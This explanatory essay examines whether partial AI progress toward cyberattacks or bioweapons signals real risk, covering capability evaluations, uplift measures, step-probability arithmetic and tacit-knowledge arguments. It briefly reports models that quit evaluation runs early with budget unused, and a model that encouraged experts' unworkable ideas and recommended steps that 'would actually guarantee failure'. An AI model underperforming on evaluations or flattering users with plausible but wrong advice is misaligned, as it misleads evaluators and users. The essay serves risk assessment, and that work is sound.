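# Whether partial progress toward a harmful outcome signals real risk

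## What partial progress is and how tests score it

AI developers, government institutes and university researchers test whether AI models could help someone cause serious harm, such as a destructive cyberattack or the release of a dangerous virus. Such harm takes many steps. Often the model completes only some of them, or completes all of them with errors, and never reaches the harmful outcome. These results are partial progress, and people who study AI risk disagree about how worrying they are.

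In a computer security test, an agent (an AI model that can run commands and react to the results) might be given a program with a known flaw and told to take control of it. After many attempts, the agent finds an input that makes the program crash, but it gets no further. Such an input is a proof of concept. It shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can trigger it. However, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not show that an attacker could do any harm with the flaw. To do harm, the attacker usually needs a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the attacker wants, such as running a program of the attacker's choice. Crashes without control were a common result for the eight public models that Lee and Brumley tested in *ExploitBench* (2026).

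In the other case, someone with a doctorate in biology spends two working days using an AI model to write a laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Most of the protocol is right, but a few steps contain critical failures, which are errors that would each be enough to make the whole procedure fail. In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported a trial of this kind in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety and capability report released with the model). Protocols written with the model's help averaged 4.3 critical failures.

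### Threat models, uplift and risk

Whether a result is partial depends on what the attacker wants. A crash that closes one browser tab is a nuisance, but if the attacker wants to knock a hospital's booking system offline, a crash may be enough.

Testers start from a threat model, a stated account of who would cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises companies to write down the attacker's skill, tools and techniques, the stages of the attack and its likely damage, and then to look for bottlenecks, the steps that most limit the chance of completing the whole task. Help with those steps matters more than help with any others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds the attacker's motives and what new things the attacker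 could do with access to the model.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a weapon that already exists. The other concerns a well-resourced team that wants a new weapon and would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists. A protocol with four fatal errors poses a different risk depending on which group has it. Anthropic's testers noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while other users carried them forward.

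Uplift is what the AI system adds: the increase in a person's chance of success, or the saving in time or cost, that comes from using it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that testers should therefore measure the person and the model together. They recommend at least three conditions, in which people work alone with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model works alone, and people work with the model. Their measure is a ratio,

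U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without it).

If 2 people in 20 finish a task unaided and 6 in 20 finish it with the model, U is 3. If nobody finishes unaided and somebody finishes with the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. If nobody finishes in either group, U is zero divided by zero, and counting successes can't show whether the model helped. No participant in the virology trial produced a complete protocol, so the comparison had to rest on the quality of the incomplete ones. Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compared against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker, and a later baseline would generally leave less for the new model to add.

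Scores for partial progress measure capability rather than risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks an AI system can perform and how competently it performs them, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A very capable model can add little risk if few people want to cause that harm or if the developer blocks the relevant requests. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that *FUSE*, their framework for measuring dangerous capability, measures potential, and that realised harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters are in place. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that a model exceeding its uplift thresholds does not show that anybody could have carried out an attack plan.

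Companies mostly set their limits by capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they do this because capability is easier to test than risk, even though it is a less direct measure.

### Five ways to score an attempt

The simplest score is pass/fail, which counts only complete success. ExploitGym, a collection of 898 software flaws described by Cheng and colleagues, works this way. To pass, an agent must run unauthorised code on the target, use it to fetch a secret string, and pass a second model's check that it used the intended flaw. An agent that only crashes the program scores the same as one that does nothing. But pass/fail scores still depend on how success is defined. Lee and Brumley complain that many earlier security tests counted a crash as success, so the same agent would pass them.

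When nearly every attempt at a hard task fails, pass/fail scores don't show real differences between models, a well-known weakness called the floor effect. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a set of ten practice break-ins. In preliminary testing, no agent captured the final target in any of them, so the team divided each break-in into checkpoints, based on solutions other people had published, and gave equal credit for each one. Ten models, chosen partly for their low price, then scored between 5% and 35%. However, an easy checkpoint counts as much as a hard one, and if the published solution skips a step or describes only one of several routes, the list of checkpoints will have the same gap.

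A severity ladder ranks what the agent achieved by how much it would matter. Lee and Brumley's ladder has 16 capabilities in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent gets the flawed code to run. In the second, it triggers the flaw, as with the crash in the opening case. In the third, it gains some control over memory inside the program's protective barrier. In the fourth, it reaches memory outside the barrier, and in the fifth, it takes over the program. Software checks each capability automatically, so an agent cannot earn credit by claiming success.

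Written work such as a protocol can't be tested by running it like a program, so graders use a rubric that assigns points to each criterion. The score depends on which criteria the rubric's writers chose. On one long virology task, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, while the older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers, which left out small sub-steps that earn points, and did not consider it a real loss of ability.

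Adding up points can also hide a fatal error, since a protocol with nine good parts still fails in the laboratory if the tenth is fatally wrong. Some rubrics therefore count fatal errors separately, as critical failures. The virology trial's rubric had 96 points and 18 checks for critical failures, and Anthropic set its threshold for a notable result at an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. It also noted that even a protocol with a perfect score would leave a large gap between the written plan and the laboratory work. Another of Anthropic's biology tests requires a design to meet five criteria at once. Every model reached the maximum on two of the five, but Mythos 5.1 met all five for only one target in ten.

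An invented example shows how much these scores can differ. An agent must enter a cyber range (a simulated network built for practice attacks) and copy a protected file. The task has ten steps. In steps 1 to 3 the agent maps the network, in steps 4 to 6 it gets onto one employee's computer, in step 7 it gains administrator rights, and in steps 8 to 10 it finds, opens and copies the file.

The agent carries out steps 1 to 6. At step 7 it tries a sensible approach, which fails. It then writes instructions for the remaining steps without being able to run them. Its instructions for steps 8 and 9 are correct, but those for step 10 contain an error that would destroy the copied file.

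| Way of scoring | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | The agent copies the file intact or scores nothing | 0 |
| Steps completed | One point for each step carried out | 6 of 10 |
| Ladder of severity | Highest of four levels: network mapped, one computer entered, administrator rights gained, file taken | Level 2 of 4 |
| Points rubric | Up to 10 points a step for the quality of the work, whether run or only written | 60 + 4 + 10 + 10 + 6 = 90 of 100 |
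| Rubric with critical failures | The same points, plus a count of errors that would each ruin the attack | 90 of 100, with 2 critical failures (steps 7 and 10) |

The agent did the same things in both cases, and the 0 and the 90 are each correct under their own rules. But an official who saw only the 0 might dismiss the result, while one who saw only the 90 might call an urgent meeting. A third of the 90 points comes from steps that the agent failed or never ran.

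The order of the steps also affects the score. If the one thing this agent could not do had come at step 2 and blocked every later step, the agent would have scored 1 out of 10 for steps completed, even with the same skills.

### Three claims about a partial result

People who cite a partial result may be making any of three claims, and they often slide from one to another.

Partial progress can mean that an attacker would already be better off with a crash or a flawed protocol than without it, even if the work as a whole fails. Anthropic has its expert testers rate uplift and feasibility on separate scales, so a plan can earn credit for saving an expert meaningful time and still lose marks for gaps that only outside expertise could close.

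A partial result can also serve as a warning. Even if it is worthless to an attacker today, it could be a good reason to prepare, because a later model may finish the job. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes tests in this role, as a way to assess when a system is approaching a threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes going further. It would keep the existing thresholds as red lines and add warning levels below the highest ones, based on how far a model reduces the bottlenecks.

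The remaining claim is that an agent's skill ends where the agent stopped. Lee and Brumley offer their ladder partly as a way to see "where AI capability ends". It can show that only if the agent was still trying when the run ended, and Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found that agents on the same benchmark often were not. Under the original rules, more than nine in ten runs ended because the agent gave up with part of its budget unused. When the researchers made one model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, keep going and changed how it summarised its earlier work, its coverage of the ladder on 21 of the flaws rose from 32.4% to 67.0%, which suggests that it had quit some of its earlier runs before reaching the limit of its ability.

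Testers can investigate a claim about a model's limits directly by giving the model more time and better tools and rerunning the test. Most of the dispute is about usefulness and warning, which are harder to investigate because they depend on what people would do with the unfinished work and what future models will be able to do.

One view is that a partial result gives an attacker nothing, because harm requires every step to work. Another is that it gives real help, because people can supply the missing steps.

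## The case that unfinished work gives an attacker nothing

Google runs a competition called v8CTF for people who can break into V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Lee and Brumley note that each of the 41 flaws in their benchmark carries a $10,000 prize for the first person to submit an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choice, but there is no prize for only causing a crash.

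Lee and Brumley make the same distinction. They call a model that crashes a program and a model that takes it over "fundamentally different in a security context", because the two tasks need different skills, in people as well as in models. Their agents also start with the patch (the published repair), which shows where the flaw is, so they treat reaching the flawed code as the minimum rather than as a result. They still see some value in the earlier stages, and they open their paper by stating that exploitation is "not a binary event". Their work supports the narrower claim that the missing part is usually the hard part, and that an attacker who has everything else is still a long way from doing harm.

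The argument goes further in biology, where even a complete set of instructions may not be enough. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that written protocols leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. She is a George Mason University researcher who studies weapons programmes and has interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she mentions biologists who say that their cells look happy but can't tell a beginner what to look for.

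Her main historical case is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make it work. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiments. The final weapon differed from the original. If trained staff with correct instructions and a sample could not manage alone, a beginner with a flawed protocol from a chatbot should do much worse. The comparison is imperfect because Stepnogorsk was producing a military weapon at scale, and a group content with a small quantity could skip some of that work.

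Other researchers make the same point about skill. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that in biology "skill rather than knowledge is often the primary barrier for an untrained person". Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, says laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship, "not from reading the entire internet". The dispute predates chatbots. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, listed among the field's myths the idea that amateur biologists could supply terrorists with useful knowledge and tools.

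*How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in 2023 the biochemist and former weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande carried a box of test tubes into the White House to brief officials. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if somebody assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Sceptics object that assembling the ingredients correctly is most of the difficulty.

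The main reply, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, from the think-tank RAND, concludes that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Researchers questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. But these conversations show only that models can put a good deal of practical advice into words, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley partly grants. She answers that some know-how is unconscious, and that some belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Neither kind would show up in a transcript. Laboratory trials are a more direct test, and the first randomised one with novices, described in The Economist's article *Bio hazards* (2026), found no significant benefit.

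### Multiplying the steps

A more general argument applies to any task in which every step has to work. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of finishing the task is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the attacker has a 95% chance of completing each of nine steps and a 5% chance of completing the other. We can compare two ways the attacker might improve.

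| Situation | Nine easy steps | Hard step | Average over the ten steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 each | 0.05 | 86% | 3% |
| Easy steps perfected | 1.00 each | 0.05 | 90.5% | 5% |
| Hard step improved | 0.95 each | 0.50 | 90.5% | 32% |

Suppose harm requires ten independent steps, nine with a 95% chance of success and one with a 5% chance. Perfecting the nine easier steps adds less than two percentage points to the chance of harm, while raising the hard step to 50% makes harm ten times as likely. A test that scored each step separately and averaged the results would give 90.5% in both cases.

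*Who Should We Fear More*, a paper in the journal Health Security, applies a chain like this to the release of a dangerous organism. Attackers in the model are "primarily limited by the most difficult step" when the steps differ in difficulty.

However, a step that is easy for one attacker can be hard for another. If a novice has a 50% chance at each of the nine easy steps and the same 5% chance at the hard one, the chance of finishing is about 1 in 10,000. An AI model that made the nine easy steps certain to succeed would raise that to 1 in 20, about 500 times higher, without helping with the hard step. Similarly, in the Health Security model, the most likely culprit is a highly capable actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits.

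The arithmetic is therefore most reassuring about skilled attackers, who could already do the easy steps. For novices, it has to be combined with the argument about hands-on skill, which gives a reason to doubt that text could teach a beginner to do nine laboratory steps perfectly.

### 92% of the criteria, 17% of the tasks

In ordinary office work, an AI agent can get most parts of a task right and still rarely complete the whole task. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal software company Harvey, gives an agent a set of documents and a short request like one a law firm's partner might send to a junior colleague. An AI judge checks the result against criteria that experts wrote, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the criteria on average across 1,235 tasks but passed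 only 16.91% of the tasks. Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, passed 13.3% of the tasks in Harvey's own test and 14.2% in one by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

The product formula accounts for a gap of this size with surprisingly few criteria. An agent that meets each of n independent criteria with probability 0.92 meets all of them with probability 0.92ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.1691 gives

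n = ln(0.1691) / ln(0.92) ≈ 21.

The real tasks are longer, though. The median task has 56 criteria, which gives a pass rate of about 1% under the formula. Even the shortest has 23, which gives about 15%. Mythos 5 passed a larger share of tasks than that, so its errors must have clustered in some tasks, leaving others with none, rather than being independent and evenly spread.

This only partly supports the sceptics. A model can meet 92% of the criteria on average and still fail five tasks in six. But multiplying that rate across 56 criteria would give a success rate of about one in a hundred, when the actual rate was one in six. An attacker's work also doesn't have to meet a senior partner's standards, so the calculation should include only the criteria on which the harm depends.

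### When steps depend on one another

An older dispute about nuclear terrorism concerned the same assumption. The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 steps an atomic terrorist would have to complete and put the chance of success at worse than one in a million, which is about what an even chance at each step gives. Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, replied that this "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment". Terrorists would have to finish some steps before they could try to get nuclear material, so for anyone who had got that far, the chance of completing those steps was 100%. They could skip others, such as having a technically sophisticated team waiting in the target country.

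Allison's correction is right, but it does not by itself justify his own high estimate of the risk. Removing five steps from a list of 20, each with an even chance of success, makes overall success 32 times as likely, but still only about 1 in 33,000. In 2004 he estimated that, if governments did no more than they were doing, terrorists would more likely than not devastate a great city with a nuclear weapon within ten years. No such attack occurred, though governments may have done more than he feared they would, and one decade without an attack proves little.

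Differences in skill are another reason that success at one step predicts success at the next. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance of passing each of ten steps and the other half have a 10% chance. About 17% of all attackers would finish, nearly all of them from the skilled half. Multiplying the average chance of 50% across the ten steps would wrongly give about one in a thousand. Someone who has passed step six is probably skilled and will probably pass step seven. By the same reasoning, an AI model's success at several hard steps is some evidence that it can pass the rest.

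### Hard steps at the end

That evidence is weak if the remaining steps are of a different kind, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that in biology they usually are. She complains that most assessments stop at the design of an organism, when a bioagent "is not a weapon". Somebody still has to produce it in quantity, keep it stable, test it and find a way to spread it. Each stage needs different skills, and the material can spoil at any of them. The American and Soviet programmes both had contamination they could not overcome and agents that failed partway through the process.

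In the Hear This Idea interview, she recalls asking a Russian weapons scientist, soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said that of course they could, and that it was easy. She then asked him to go through the whole process. At each stage he thought of something else the group would need to know or another specialist it would need to recruit, and by the end he had changed his mind. American veterans reacted the same way. These are recollections, not measurements, and the veterans knew how states had built weapons, which may not be the only way. Still, people who had done the work forgot how hard it was until they were asked to list the steps.

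Putting finished parts together can also be hard. In Lee and Brumley's benchmark, an agent that has shown a capability once keeps the credit, even if its later attempts can't reproduce it. This rule is meant to let agents build the parts of an exploit separately before joining them, but it also means an agent can collect credit for several capabilities without ever having a program that uses them together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a similar problem in weapons programmes, which have to coordinate people, materials and stages of work over many years.

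Still, the hardest step doesn't have to come last. If the model has already done it and only routine work remains, the argument from chains supports the opposite conclusion, that the unfinished work is very useful to an attacker.

### Second attempts and easier targets

The product formula gives the chance of success for a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If an attacker can repeat only the hard step, with a 5% chance each time, 14 independent tries give a 51% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁴). In the ten-step example, this helps the attacker about as much as raising the hard step's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.5.

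Repeated tries are less independent than this suggests. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 office and web tasks, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 succeeded 61.7% of the time on a single try. If tries were independent, the model would succeed at least once in three tries on 94% of the tasks, but it did so on 66.7%. Part of the gap arises because roughly a quarter of the tasks are impossible as published. Among the rest, the model solved about nine in ten within three tries, while independent tries would have solved nearly all. Anthropic presents this pattern as reliability, because the model consistently solves the tasks it can solve, but it also means that a model that has failed a task once will probably fail it again.

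The consequences of a failed attempt also matter. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt at a real target, which is why buyers of exploits care so much about stability. An exploit that works one time in five may alert the victim the other four times. But an attacker can download the same browser and practise in private as often as necessary. Biology has no equivalent. At Stepnogorsk, each round of trial and error took laboratory work, and the rounds went on for years.

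Attackers can also look for easier targets. Lee and Brumley chose V8 because it is a hard target, and even within V8 the public models did much better on some flaws than on others. Several gained some control over memory from a class of flaws in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser, but none did so from flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. An attacker who can use any flaw would pick from the first group, so an average over all 41 flaws understates what that attacker could do. This applies less to someone who wants to break into one particular hospital, because they have fewer flaws to choose from.

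Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in the interview that experience with anthrax is not much help with plague, let alone with a virus. Groups that fail with one organism and switch to another, hoping for an easier time, have to start learning from the beginning. She sees this as one reason why terrorist groups have usually failed.

### Wrong answers that look right

Unfinished work can also leave an attacker worse off than no work. Joe Torres, a researcher on the laboratory trial with novices, told The Economist that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In Anthropic's tests, when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the model often encouraged them and added detail instead of suggesting an alternative. One evaluator noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had recommended steps "which would actually guarantee failure".

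Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the people who need the model's help are the least able to judge it. Suppose a protocol has 40 steps and a novice knows that four are wrong, but not which four. There are 91,390 possible combinations, and a novice who can test only the final result could work for a lifetime without finding the right one. Testing after every step would take only 40 checks. Most real work lies between these extremes, so the strength of the argument depends on how early a mistake can be detected and whether the person would recognise it.

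The same reasoning gives a rough test for whether imperfect leads are worth having. If a share q of the leads are right, each right one saves S hours, and each lead takes c hours to check, then the average gain per lead is

qS − c.

Suppose one in 20 of a model's leads is right and saves an attacker 80 hours of work. If checking each lead takes eight hours, the attacker loses an average of four hours per lead and would do better to ignore the model. With the same error rate but one-hour checks, the attacker gains an average of three hours per lead.

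In software security, AI agents already do much of the checking that used to waste people's time. *In the last 3-4 months, AI models have made an immense jump* (Payer, 2026) describes how unchecked AI reports flooded bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, and how many open-source developers complained publicly. Newer systems still begin by producing hundreds of mostly incomplete reports, but they pass them to another agent to improve instead of sending them straight to a developer. A crash is easier to check than a written report, because anyone can run the input and see whether the program fails.

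Biologists can't check their leads so easily. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that even experts have to test a model's suggestions in the laboratory, so c stays high and the argument from misleading answers is stronger in biology. That argument could still weaken if the answers improve. Torres told The Economist that models released after the trial seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences, which would raise q even if every check took as long as before.

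## The case that unfinished work helps when people complete it

When an AI model gets a step wrong, an attacker using it can redo the step, ask a colleague or try another tool. People who worry about partial progress therefore argue that testing the model alone measures the wrong thing. They want to know how much more likely a person is to succeed with the model's unfinished work than without it.

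Vaccaro and colleagues take this position. They argue that most safety tests use people only to judge a model's output, even though the danger comes from people who act on it. Testers who try to get harmful material out of a model usually stop once they have it, so they don't learn whether a user could act on it.

Researchers use the word "uplift" for this kind of help in more than one way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers focus on whether the added capability creates or amplifies a risk, while studies of human performance count any measurable improvement. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the simplest exact definition is a difference:

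uplift = P(success with the model's output) − P(success without it)

Suppose a harmful task has ten independent steps and a model reliably does eight of them. An expert has a 0.7 chance of completing any one step, and a novice has a 0.1 chance. Each would have to do all ten steps without the model, but only two with it.

| Person | Chance alone | Chance with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
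| Expert | 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% | 0.7² = 49% | 46 percentage points | 17 |
| Novice | 0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion | 0.1² = 1% | 1 percentage point | 100 million |

A pass/fail test of the model alone would score it at zero because it never finishes the task. But the same eight steps help the expert a great deal and the novice only a little.

The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer instead ranks the novice above the expert. It is good at identifying people who had almost no chance before, but a novice whose chances have grown a hundred million times still fails 99 times in 100. Estimating harm requires multiplying the difference in each person's chance of success by the number of people who would try. On these figures, 46 novices would add about as many successes as one expert. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a similar contrast for governments, which may gain less from AI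 in relative terms because they are already capable. But even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a government combines it with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories.

The expert's gain also depends on which steps the model does. If the expert already had a 95% chance of succeeding at each of the eight steps, the model's help would raise their overall chance of success only from 33% to 49%. And if one of the two remaining steps had a 5% chance of success, the expert's overall chance would be only 3.5% even with the model's help, which is the sceptics' point about bottlenecks.

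### Experts who call the model a force multiplier

For the April 2026 system card, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to try to plan a biological or chemical catastrophe with Claude Mythos Preview. They rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that it gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic called the model a "force-multiplier", and the experts said it could compress weeks of reading across several disciplines into one session. Most of them produced a plan they thought had only narrow gaps, although closing them still took substantial outside expertise.

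Anthropic also gave the model to ten biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had up to 16 hours to write a similar plan. Outside graders found technical gaps in even the best plans and judged no plan both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

This is weaker evidence than its resemblance to the example of the expert and the novice suggests. Anthropic notes that experts can work out credible plans without a model, so the quality of their plans does not show how much the model helped. The company therefore relies on the experts' own ratings. These ratings are impressions, and Anthropic does not report a comparison group of experts who did the same work without the model.

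Anthropic's later judgements go further. In June 2026, it wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare specialists whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. An outside review by MCNAIR found that this second conclusion rests mostly on tests where the model failed to give its users good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated advice. Testing people and models together can therefore lower an estimate of danger as well as raise it.

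David Brumley, one of the two researchers behind ExploitBench, makes a similar claim about computer security. The public models tested usually stopped short of taking over a program, but Brumley, writing for the security company Bugcrowd, calls them "increasingly useful accelerators for skilled researchers". He infers this from how far the models got by themselves. The benchmark did not measure how much faster skilled people worked with them. Bugcrowd also has some commercial interest in the claim, because it sells AI developers the environments in which models practise these skills.

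### When some of the eight steps are wrong

The expert's 49% assumes that all eight steps are correct and that the expert can use them as they are. This is the most serious weakness in the example. If each of the model's steps is right with probability r, and the expert follows them without checking, the chance of success is

P = r⁸ × 0.7².

If r is 0.9, the expert's chance falls from 49% to 21%. If r is 0.7, it falls to 3%, no better than working alone. If r is below 0.7, the expert would do better to ignore the model.

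Anthropic's virology trial gives a rough idea of what r might be. Besides testing biologists who used Mythos Preview, the company had the model write five protocols on its own as an agent. These averaged 4.0 critical failures out of a possible 18, so the model avoided about 78% of them. If r were 0.78, the expert in the example would have a 7% chance of success. That is more than double the expert's chance when working alone, but far below 49%. The checks in the trial are not the same as steps, so this is only an illustration.

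The trial raises another problem for the claim that people will complete the model's work. The 12 biologists who used the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, slightly more than the model working alone as an agent. They did significantly better than people who had only the internet, so the model helped them, but on average they don't seem to have improved on what it could do alone. However, the groups were small, and the agent had additional tools. The best participant's protocol had two critical failures, while the agent's had between three and five, which is one sign that people can add something.

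How much of the gain remains depends on whether the expert notices the errors. Suppose r is 0.9 and the expert redoes each wrong step they catch, with the usual 0.7 chance of success.

| Share of the model's errors that the expert catches | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Half | 29% |
| All | 38% |

Novices are probably near the top of this table. Several of Anthropic's experts thought the model helps users most with subjects they know little about. One warned that this might be partly an illusion, since people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

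The example may also underestimate novices, because it gives them only a 0.1 chance at each of the last two steps. A model that cannot do a step might still explain it well enough to improve a novice's chance of doing it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models did better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. If a novice's chance at each of the last two steps rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the chance of finishing would rise from 1% to 16%. However, results on computer tasks are poor evidence of a similar gain on steps done at a laboratory bench.

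### Combining several attempts

An attacker can also combine attempts that failed in different places. Suppose a model gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time. A single attempt has an 11% chance of getting all ten right, and three separate attempts have a 29% chance of including at least one that is completely right. But an attacker who picks the best version of each step from the three attempts gets stuck only if all three versions of some step are wrong. For any one step, the chance of that is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the chance of assembling ten correct steps is

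(1 − 0.2³)¹⁰ ≈ 92%.

None of the three attempts needs to have succeeded for this to work.

The same reasoning applies when an attacker has several routes to the same place. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. They multiply the probabilities of the steps an attack needs, but where either of two techniques would be enough, they use

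P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B),

which assumes that the techniques succeed or fail independently. Two techniques with an even chance each give a 75% chance of getting through.

People can also combine their skills in this way. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and are still limited by their own expertise and physical skill. An organised group can divide the work and share equipment, so it can put the same information to practical use.

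The 92% figure assumes the attacker knows which version of each step is right. An attacker who chooses at random has an 80% chance at each step and an 11% chance overall, the same as with a single attempt. The chosen versions also have to fit together, and a step from one attempt may not work with the next step from another. Anthropic's repeated office tasks showed that a model that fails at something once will probably fail at it again. If it always fails at steps 9 and 10, more attempts won't help, though a different model or a person might.

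Adding people also creates a risk for the attacker, because any of them can back out. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, planned to spray a toxin in a Tokyo subway station. According to *Aum Shinrikyo* (Olson, 1999), the plan failed because one member chose not to load the devices.

### Saving skilled people's time

Unfinished work can also help an attacker who could already finish without it. For example, a criminal group might have 1,000 hours of skilled labour a year. If each attack takes 100 hours and has a 5% chance of success, the group can make ten attempts a year and expect one success every two years. If a model saves the group 50 hours per attack by doing routine work, the group can make 20 attempts a year and expect one success every year, even though each attack is no more likely to succeed.

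Murray and colleagues separate these two kinds of gain. What they call efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift compares the number of attacks:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker, without AI)

In the criminal group example, volume uplift is 2 and efficacy uplift is 1. Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems available in 2025 would raise expected damage in seven of their nine scenarios. They did not find that AI consistently helped weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

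Their results are also the best evidence against the argument from saved time. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of the change in risk in any of the nine scenarios. The estimators reasoned that more attacks attract more police attention, and that attackers lack the infrastructure to run many more. Most attackers may therefore not be limited mainly by skilled time. In two scenarios, espionage by the most capable organisations and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage even fell, partly because the estimators thought that AI tools could mislead skilled operators and slow them down.

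These figures are weak estimates, not observations. Most came from an AI model playing five security experts. Nine human experts assessed one scenario and expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did. Some of the apparent falls in risk arose because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the most expensive outcomes. The estimates were also for AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so the worry about slowing down skilled operators may already be out of date.

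In biology, the value of condensing weeks of reading into a session depends on how much of the project is reading. The saving is large if the project is mostly reading, but if reading is only a tenth of the project and laboratory work is the rest, eliminating the reading shortens the project by a tenth.

### Harm that comes in degrees

Many attacks do some harm even when they fall short of their goal, but a pass/fail score doesn't count it. Software defenders already take this lesser harm into account. A bug that only crashes a program lets an attacker knock it offline, and Brumley says a security team would normally ask for a fix without making it a high priority. If an attacker can get past the program's protective barrier and read or change memory there, the fix becomes urgent, though it may still wait for the next scheduled update. If an attacker can run any code, defenders usually recommend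 an immediate fix.

A flawed result does partial harm only if it reaches a victim and still has some effect. A protocol that produces no virus infects nobody, however many of its steps were right. In software, an exploit that causes a crash instead of a takeover does a different kind of harm rather than less of the same kind, and it may be useless to someone who wants to steal data unnoticed.

### Aum Shinrikyo

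Aum Shinrikyo tried to cause mass casualties with both biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks apparently harmed almost nobody, but its attacks with sarin, a nerve agent, killed people in two cities. The main history, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), draws on interviews with former leaders of the cult and was led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises its findings on the biological programme.

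The cult had far more resources than most terrorist groups. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on its weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology. By the study's estimate, the cult made about 450 tonnes of a liquid that it hoped contained botulinum toxin. Mice exposed to the liquid showed no effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become ill. The cult released the liquid around Tokyo anyway.

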